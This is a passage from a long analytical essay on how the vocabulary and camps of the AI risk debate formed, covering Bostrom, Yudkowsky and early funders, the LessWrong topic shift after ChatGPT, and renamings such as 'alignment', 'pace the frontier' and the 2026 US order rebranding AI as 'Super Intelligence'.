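A company could therefore keep separate teams and thresholds but say which dangers it has tested for, because calling a system "safe" without naming those dangers claims too much under either definition.

### Is the division locked in?

In 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, Prunkl proposed dividing the subject along four dimensions instead. People could also have sorted dangers by cause, as the *International AI Safety Report* later did when it divided them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under that scheme, a biased hiring program and a model that deceives its makers might both be malfunctions.

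The division is harder to attribute to chance. The fields use different methods and evidence, and members of the public also seem to distinguish between the two kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. But this difference doesn't explain why people should have to choose between them.

There is good evidence that the split perpetuates itself. Researchers tend to write with people they already know, submit to the conferences where those people publish, and review one another's work. According to Roytburg and Miller, even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, tended to put their topics in separate tracks in its call for papers. To measure the split, researchers have to sort papers or headlines into two groups, which makes the groups look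 more natural.

Informed people have also tried to end the division, so far without success. Prunkl criticized the labels, Stix and Maas proposed a truce, and Kasirzadeh argued that present harms could accumulate into an existential disaster. Recent studies mostly use "safety" and "ethics" where earlier ones used "long term" and "near term", but the two camps remain, so wording can't be the main thing keeping them apart. Conferences, careers and funding probably matter more, and they are hard to change. The division is therefore a more plausible case of lock-in than the terms "existential risk" or "frontier AI", although it isn't clear how many researchers on either side would want to merge.

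## Whether a few early voices set the terms

People who say that a few early writers set the terms of the AI debate may mean that they chose its words, chose its topics, or caused the belief that AI might kill everyone. Critics often make all three claims at once, but each could be true without the others. For example, a writer can name a fear that people already have, or get everybody talking about a subject without changing anyone's mind.

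### Four institutes and one book

In the spring of 2014 very few people studied catastrophic risks from AI. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, publicised the article and quoted its remark that there was "little serious research" on the subject outside small nonprofits. The article named four of these: Bostrom's institute, MIRI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

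According to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, one of the institutes their article mentioned. Tegmark had also just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. Readers who didn't know this could easily have taken the article for the verdict of four unconnected scientists.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits it, more than any other book, with moving concern about AI from "silly" to "serious". It reached 17th place on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers for August, which is respectable for a dense work of philosophy, but its influence depended more on who read it than on how many people did. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter,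 adding that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and that Bill Gates also recommended it. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that the book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

That autumn Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and Hawking then told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Scientific American claimed that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. This probably gives Tegmark too much credit, since Musk and Gates had both praised Bostrom's book. Either way, the famous warnings of that period were not independent of one another.

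### Who paid

A few rich people paid for much of the early work. Bostrom founded his institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made millions in technology. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the founders of the Cambridge centre in 2012. It also records a European Research Council grant to Bostrom and a $10 million donation from Musk to the Future of Life Institute. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the applications for Musk's money, so Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the danger, also had some say in which academics got grants to study it.

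Funding grew later. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added money through his Future Fund, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. These are only some of the field's funders.

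Relying on so few donors can discourage criticism. When Cremer and Kemp published their attack on existential risk studies in 2021, Cremer reported that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. One disagreement was over whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is only Cremer's side of the story, but the worry about funding was reasonable for researchers who had few other places to apply.

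### The transhumanist inheritance

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the vocabulary to a cluster of ideas they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work, became a dominant goal of the industry. Gebru and Torres argue that the goal comes from this cluster, and that the cluster descends from Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second, which hoped to improve people with genetic technology. On this view, the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction have the same source, because both assume that superhuman machines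 are coming and will matter more than anything else.

The biographical part of this argument is well supported. Khatchadourian reports that in 1996 Bostrom joined the online discussion group of the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who hoped to abolish death and colonise the universe. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky had belonged to the same group, as had Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute. When Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, his readers were mostly other transhumanists.

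The link to eugenics is less informative. People can inherit an idea without sharing its original purpose, and the origin of a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. Some people in the cluster are now building AGI, while Yudkowsky, who also belongs to it, wants to stop them. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. That is a fair answer to the charge that these people are callous, but it doesn't address the history of their ideas.

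### How the field recruited

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, looks at how the ideas spread after the first generation. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The introduction imagines a student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make them safer. Such people carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

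This is a good example of increasing returns, because each recruit makes it easier to find and train the next. The effect is more literal on LessWrong, where users earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts, and users with more karma have stronger votes. People whose writing the community already likes therefore have more influence over what newcomers see.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that the field developed its ideas outside universities, and may have lost some of the strengths of academia along with its weaknesses. But researchers in every field recruit students and reward work they approve of. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth, so their paper can't show whether AI safety was unusually closed. The paper is better at explaining how a vocabulary could survive inside the field than why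 a prime minister or a newspaper editor would adopt it.

### A story that suited the companies

Other critics blame a different small group. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces a journal issue whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, think "a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can say in their field's mainstream publications.

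*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act threatened profits. Von der Leyen then repeated the companies' warning about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules they had drawn up in the United States.

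Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have documents that prove this motive. He thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on the story in secret. His best evidence is that Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. That looks bad, but someone who fears being overtaken may sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone.

The tobacco comparison also partly undercuts his argument. Cigarette makers did not announce that their product might be far deadlier than doctors believed, because that would have invited strict regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly argues that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

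In October 2026, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that society had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. But the earlier warnings he lists came from Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, none of whom ran an AI company. Bostrom had taken his argument to a presidential commission in Washington by November 2015, a month before OpenAI was founded.

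Ball is more convincing when complaining that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. After Coxon's resignation, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Companies can benefit from journalists' deference without having invented the extinction story, and their employees' version of it will get more airtime than a philosopher's.

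### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear of losing control of intelligent machines is older than Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that computers would probably surpass their inventors, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't say whether this would be good or bad. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), was gloomier. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he warned that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer".

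In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described how machines could come to far surpass human intelligence. If people built a machine more intelligent than themselves, it could design an even better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

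None of these men could have got the idea from Bostrom; they influenced him. They are the best evidence that the founders did not invent the topic. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who knew Good, told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz was surprised to see people outside the field studying this one like a Bible.

But these early warnings didn't produce a research field. AI researchers mostly put the question aside after their first programs disappointed them, and many gave up on building a general mind. By the 1990s that left the subject largely to transhumanists, who revived the worry and organised it.

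If the early voices hadn't set the terms of the debate, somebody else probably would have. This fits Bostrom's own view that if history started again, the industrial revolution might happen at another time or place, but the same inventions would eventually appear. Similarly, once machines could hold a conversation and write software, people would surely have wondered who was going to be in control. But the first person to raise the question might have been a specialist in computer security rather than a transhumanist, and would probably have used other words and worried about other things first.

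### What changed the experts' minds

AI researchers heard the founders' arguments years before many took them seriously. In 2009 Horvitz, who led their main professional association, organised a meeting at Asilomar in California. One group discussed short-term problems, such as criminals using AI, and another discussed long-term ones, so the profession was already dividing the subject this way. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Some worried that transhumanists had created a "perception of urgency" that would cause needless alarm.

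In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that ended very differently. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter asking for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Between the two meetings, Bostrom's book had come out, and deep learning, which trains neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced a series of surprises. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that teaching machines to describe images would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. From these two meetings alone, we can't separate the effect of the book from that of the technology.

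The AI researcher David Krueger, who was starting his doctorate around this time, remembers that the arguments achieved little by themselves. Many of his colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy. Stuart Russell began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013, before the book appeared, but people around Krueger dismissed him as a specialist in outdated methods. By 2016 the responses were more polite. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe some work on computer vision.

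Krueger says it took language models to convince the profession that the problems were real. He thinks the founders were right and that none of the early criticisms of the book was very good, so he has no obvious reason to understate how many people it persuaded.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also played down the danger at first, according to Krueger. Bengio soon accepted that a few people should work on it, but still thought other problems were more pressing. By 2023 both men were alarmed, and Hinton left Google so he could speak more freely.

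Strictly speaking, they did not reach this view independently. The arguments had been around them for years, Hinton has spoken of an "existential threat", and he adjusts his estimate of the danger to account for other people's views. But for most of a decade the arguments had not alarmed either man, and the main thing that changed was the technology. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than a loyal follower's, but weaker than that of someone who had never heard the arguments.

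### The founders' own forum

If the founders fixed the topics anywhere, they should have done so on LessWrong. A quantitative study of the forum covered 884 posts on AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers read a sample and distinguished "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using existing chatbots to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used a program to measure which set each post resembled more. The program matched the human readers' agreed verdict on 85 percent of 40 test posts.

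The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent after it. When the researchers left out posts that were hard for the program to classify, they still found a moderate shift of 0.41 standard deviations. The shift after GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29, and was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts.

Yudkowsky's forum changed its emphasis within a year because of a product he had no part in making. But about 60 percent of the posts were still abstract, and the "tangible" ones were mostly about deliberate misuse, not discrimination or lost jobs. The averages can't show whether established writers changed topics or newcomers brought different interests.

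The researchers concluded that the forum had not divided into camps, because up to 94 percent of authors wrote posts of both kinds. That can't be 94 percent of all 454 authors. At most 39.5 percent of the 884 posts, or about 349, were tangible, so even if each had a different author, only 77 percent of authors could have written one. Perhaps the researchers counted a post as both kinds if it resembled both.

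Among the most clear-cut posts, the overlap fell to 2.3 percent, but the average author had written only two posts of any kind, so few authors could have appeared on both sides. The human readers had trouble sorting the posts because so many discussed both kinds of risk, which is better evidence against separate camps.

### Words, topics and belief

The founders of the debate chose some of its words. Bostrom gave it "existential risk" and made "superintelligence" widely known. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) searched a related literature, on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and found Bostrom's name in 26.6 percent of the items and Yudkowsky's in 13.0 percent. That is considerable reach for two people, although a mention doesn't imply agreement.

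Even so, Bostrom's name was not enough to make a term catch on. He used "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. The same history found only 33 items on Google Scholar containing both the phrase and his name, and writers associated with effective altruism seemed to have written at least half of them. Other people supplied much of the remaining vocabulary, including p(doom), the Terminator and the policy meaning of "frontier AI".

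The evidence for the founders' influence is strongest on the choice of topics, at least within AI safety. Bostrom had planned a book about existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, until the chapter on AI outgrew the others. The institutes and donors around him then made loss of control to a superintelligence the field's central problem. When other researchers turned to privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he told Khatchadourian he feared that such work "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term". This is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of long-term risks draws attention away from present harms. But he had no such influence over AI ethics, which developed around other harms, or over most AI researchers, who in 2015 were busy with more immediate problems.

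The claim that the founders caused the belief has the least support. Turing and Wiener reached a similar view without them, and many experts who knew the founders' arguments did not worry until the machines improved.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. If so, the early voices also spread their belief indirectly, by helping to bring about the chatbots that later alarmed Hinton and the public. They probably hastened such chatbots by a few years at most, since other companies were also developing language models.

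## Attempts to change the words, from "Friendly AI" to "Super Intelligence"

A locked-in word should survive attempts to replace it, so those attempts are the best evidence about the early vocabulary. Since 2013, people have renamed an institute, a research problem, two government bodies, a series of summits and, in the United States, artificial intelligence itself. They had very different amounts of power over the words they wanted to change.

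### Two names the founders gave up

Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee what will happen. In December 2012 Singularity University, a larger organisation that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives about new technology, bought the institute's name, web address and annual conference. A month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

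Changing the institute's name to MIRI was easy, because an organisation decides what to call itself. The change didn't stop others from talking about the singularity, and Kurzweil still used the word in a book title in 2024. MIRI shifted from conferences to mathematical research at about the same time, but it could have done that under the old name.

Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for AI that would benefit people instead of harming them. He capitalized the F to show that he didn't mean good manners, though many readers probably thought he did. In 2014 Stuart Russell wrote about machines "provably aligned with human values", while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called much the same subject "the control problem". MIRI put "aligning" in the title of its research agenda, and within a few years "alignment" was the usual word.

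"Friendly AI" was in use thirteen years before "alignment", but "alignment" quickly replaced it, partly because the field was tiny, no law or job title contained the old term, and Yudkowsky, who coined it, was among those who dropped it. "Alignment" also sounds like engineering, and people can work on it without believing that superintelligence is near, so AI companies could set up alignment teams without seeming to endorse Yudkowsky.

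The meaning of "alignment" widened as more people used the word. In 2022 OpenAI described training its language models to follow users' instructions as aligning them. This work is related to the original problem, because a machine that ignores instructions is hard to control, but researchers can do it without ever thinking about extinction.

The meaning of "AI safety" widened in a similar way as companies began to use "safety" for filters that stop a chatbot from giving offence. Around 2022 Yudkowsky responded with "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term made clumsy on purpose so that nobody could use it for such filters. Unlike Ahmed and Silva, who thought "AI safety" covered too little, he thought it had come to include too much besides survival.

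Some bloggers took up his term, but no government or large company seems to have done so. A civil servant would struggle to use it in a budget request, and it excludes potential allies who worry about AI for other reasons. Because the term was partly a joke, its failure is only weak evidence that "AI safety" is hard to replace.

### Institutes and summits lose "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

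If Hogarth was right, the new name described the institute's existing work more accurately. But the change mattered to people who wanted the institute to study discrimination, because it is harder to argue that this is a security institute's job than a safety institute's.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who explained the change at the time by saying that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

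Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the same body early access to their models for review before release. Platformer wrote that this looked much like the arrangement under Biden. The Trump administration had removed the word "safety" from the body's name. Once the models became more capable, it returned to one of the safety institute's main purposes, so the name was a poor guide to the policy in both years.

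Governments changed the titles of their AI summits even more freely, because each host was naming a single event and had no documents to revise. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The meeting in Seoul, between the British and French summits, was called simply the AI Seoul Summit.

The subjects of the summits changed too. Jobs, culture and the environment got more attention in Paris than at Bletchley, and the Indian hosts emphasised development. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he noted had been the title a couple of years before. But the hosts surely decided what to discuss before they chose a word for it. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, kept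 the title *International AI Safety Report* through both later summits.

### From "pause" to "pace"

In 2026 the campaigners' own word changed from "pause" to "pace". The open letter of March 2023 had called for a pause. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei titled an essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

Amodei had no authority over other companies, but his phrase quickly caught on among them. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right". Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with proposals for legislation. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI suggested that pacing could be helped by measuring perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of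 text. OpenAI also released figures showing how perplexity had changed in its models over time.

A pause is easy to check, at least in principle, because a company that starts a large training run has broken it. Pacing is harder to check because it is a matter of degree. If a company takes seven months to train a model that would have taken six, it can say that it is pacing the frontier, and outsiders can't know how long the training would otherwise have taken. This is presumably why executives who would never agree to stop can agree to pace development. *We Did Warn You*, a satirical blog post, cites a Washington Post report from October that found little evidence of an industry-wide slowdown after the executives' earlier calls for one.

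The vaguer word "pace" came with some firmer commitments. Amodei's first step was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, Altman promised to match it, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later announced it was allowing embedded evaluators in at least some form. The 2023 letter had asked for more and got nothing comparable from the companies. Whether "pace" is a useful compromise or a way to avoid one depends on whether somebody can say what speed is too fast.

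### Trump's search for a better adjective

These people changed words that they owned or that few others used. In September 2026 Donald Trump attempted something much harder.

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the renaming to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence" because the technology was "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". An order he signed on 2 June 2026 still had the old term in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). On 19 September he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the name would instead be "Super Intelligence".

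He seemed unsure whether it would work. "Let's see if I have any power," he told the Assembly. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't."

Trump objected that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The journalist Brian Merchant guessed that Trump had mostly come across the word in front of "sweetener". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, gave another reason, which was that the old name implied "simply imitating or automating human intelligence".

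The change to "Super Intelligence" also had a political motive. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes it as an attempt to improve AI's reputation during a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. The article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

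### What the order requires

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order is short and has three main sections, each with a different purpose.

The first gives the reasons. It says that American scientists named the field of artificial intelligence seventy years ago, and that the executive branch will now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead and "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

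The second lists where the new words belong: letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies must use them "to the maximum extent permitted by law", but don't have to revise old regulations, contracts or grants.

The order's third section gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set.

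This definition is far broader than the one researchers use, and many experts doubt that superintelligence in the researchers' sense exists yet. Under the order, a program that learns to recognise spam is Super Intelligence because it makes predictions for a purpose that somebody gave it. So is a program that helps a benefits office decide which claims to investigate. Section 1 says that the most advanced systems far exceed what the inventors of the old name imagined, but section 3 applies the new name to all other systems as well.

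Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, observes that the order has no penalties and puts no duties on private companies. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey expects the main nuisance to be having two sets of terms for the same systems. A company might receive a federal form about SI while its contracts, its policies and its state's laws refer to AI.

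The provision of the order most likely to matter gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. He also had to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI and which statutes Congress would need to amend.

As with California's "frontier model", changing only the name in a law would have no effect, but changing the definition could have a large effect. If Congress limited "Super Intelligence" to the most capable systems and substituted it for "artificial intelligence" in every federal statute, laws that now cover the benefits program would no longer cover it. Mondaq's list of statutes that Congress might amend includes the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, which deal mainly with research and industry.

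The deadline fell on 28 November, as IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate* noted. By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had delivered the proposal. The order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so he may have delivered it privately.

### Who switched

Federal agencies mostly obeyed. The dates below come from Hendrix, Arnold & Porter and two IBTimes UK articles, *The Path To Losing All 50 States* and *It's Super Intelligence* (2026). The details about the Pentagon and the rewritten websites come from the Russian site 72news.ru, in an article based largely on a report in The Atlantic.

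| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | An official told diplomats to change every reference in their documents | After Trump's speech of 22 September |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Posted a notice that it was updating its communications | By early November |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Held a roundtable under the new name; also used it in its list of priorities for 2027 | 9 November (roundtable) |
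| Food and Drug Administration | Began using the new terms in public communications, and told companies that they had no new obligations | 16 November |
| Commerce Department | Used the new terms in a notice about an export programme | 27 November |
| Energy, Labor and Homeland Security departments | Rewrote their websites, leaving traces of the old name | By early December |
| Pentagon | Renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office after super intelligence | Autumn 2026 |

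Military reporters covered the Pentagon's change of wording with some scepticism. In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) noted that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

Officials also began to correct people who said "AI". On 13 November, while an unexplained telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied. Hendrix thought he was almost joking. 72news.ru reports that a lawyer seeking a seat on the SEC corrected himself during his Senate hearing to refer to a super intelligence agent. Trump himself sometimes forgets, and said "AI" in an interview in October.

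Companies were free to ignore the order, but some of their leaders responded to it. Musk said he would rename his AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI but had set no date, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). 72news.ru says the change has since happened, but Bloomberg was still calling him chief executive of SpaceXAI at the end of November. Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with Meta's investors, and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, defended it on television.

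Tech leaders had reason to stay on good terms with the president. On 8 October, according to Arnold & Porter, Trump wrote that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". Salon reported the threat alongside tech leaders' support in *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026). The Atlantic's report, as 72news.ru summarises it, suggests that "super intelligence" is more likely to become a test of loyalty than a legal requirement. If so, some people may use the term because it is unpopular, since using a word that everyone uses doesn't prove loyalty.

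News organisations, including those that usually support Trump, mostly kept using "AI". On 28 November he complained that Fox News and the Wall Street Journal never used his term, and singled out the presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". The next day Bream still said "AI", and told viewers that whatever people called the technology, "the questions are still the same". Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Orwellian Effort To Force A 'Mandatory' AI Rebrand* quotes a post by her colleague Brit Hume, who wrote that Trump was free to call it Super Intelligence and everyone else was free not to. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, replied with a post that repeated "Artificial Intelligence" five times.

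### Could a regulator make the word compulsory?

In his complaint about Bream, Trump added that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates stock markets and what companies tell their investors, so it has no authority over what a Fox presenter says. Neither Trump nor the SEC explained who would have to comply, and by the end of November the SEC had not announced such a rule.

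The SEC has some ways to pressure listed companies to use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg article, explains that the SEC could issue guidance, or have its staff ask companies why their filings still say "AI". It could also define the term and treat similar ones as misleading. A binding rule would probably require a formal process in which the SEC weighed the costs of switching, and companies could argue in court that the rule violated their freedom of speech.

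They would have a precedent in a 2015 appeals court ruling that struck down part of an SEC rule about minerals that financed fighting in and around the Congo. The court objected that the rule forced companies to describe their own products in the government's words. According to 72news.ru, William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC's investment management division, also doubts that the agency could enforce Trump's term even with every tool it has.

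Making the term "super intelligence" compulsory would also risk misleading investors. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. If it now made a company describe its spam filter as super intelligence, it would be requiring exaggeration in documents that investors rely on. The company could point to the official definition, but a small investor may never have read it.

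A year earlier, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) had argued in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that companies should disclose the ordinary commercial risks of AI in their filings and leave out the other story about AI risk, that of a runaway superintelligence. An SEC rule could put the word "superintelligence" in every filing without giving investors any information about either kind of risk.

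### How a warning became a boast

Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" widely known with a book about how superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. The White House now writes the term as "super intelligence" and uses it to express pride in American technology.

This was less of a reversal than it seems, because "superintelligence" describes how capable a machine is, not whether it is dangerous. Bostrom argued separately that such a machine could be dangerous, and anyone can use the word without his arguments. Companies had already begun to do so. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his new company Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta called its AI division Superintelligence Labs. Some critics thought even the warnings were boastful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and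 themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it.

Campaigners still need the older meaning of "superintelligence". In October 2025, a new Statement on Superintelligence opposed building it under anything like present conditions, as one signatory paraphrased it in *AI 139: The Overreach Machines*. On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that progressives also envisaged a Department of Artificial Intelligence, a name Trump's officials would now refuse to acknowledge.

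Sanders and Casar can prevent this confusion in a bill by defining "superintelligence", but in conversation the word sounds identical to "Super Intelligence". An official who hears a demand to ban it can reply that the government already uses it. The White House applied the term to America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services and should eventually be able to get help renewing a passport. Anyone who calls for a halt to superintelligence may seem to be objecting to that website.

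Trump used the word in much this way at the United Nations. He ridiculed the idea that AI could "kill us all", and the next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". People who want international control mostly want it for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Kratsios used their word to reject their proposal, but didn't discuss the danger that had led them to make it.

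The boast may backfire. Officials who insist that the technology is real and very powerful can't easily dismiss warnings about its power as science fiction. Someone who had never worried about "artificial intelligence" might find "super intelligence" more alarming. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argued two days after the speech that the extinction story was already sidelining Trump's nationalist version, to the benefit of Anthropic and OpenAI. No experiment seems to have compared how people react to the two names, so we don't know whether the order improved or worsened AI's reputation.

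### Which words could people change?

Names were easy to change when one organisation owned them. MIRI, the two government institutes and the summit hosts could choose new names without permission, and everyone else went along because they had no reason to keep using the old ones. We can learn little about lock-in from these cases, because it depends on how many separate people would have to switch.

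Pierson's example of the metric system suggested that a government could move a whole country to a new convention, and within two months of Trump's order much of the executive branch had switched to "SI". But an order can solve the problem of getting everyone to switch at once only if they want to switch. Having one system of measurement benefits a country, but newspapers have nothing to gain from "SI", because their readers and people in other countries already know what "AI" means.

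Where nobody had authority over the wording, the replacement terms that caught on were those that committed their users to less. People could say "alignment" without believing in superintelligence, and "pace" without agreeing to stop. "AI notkilleveryoneism" implied a belief that most people didn't hold, and it remained a joke among insiders. These are only three cases, but they suggest that advocates should expect a new word to become vaguer as it spreads.

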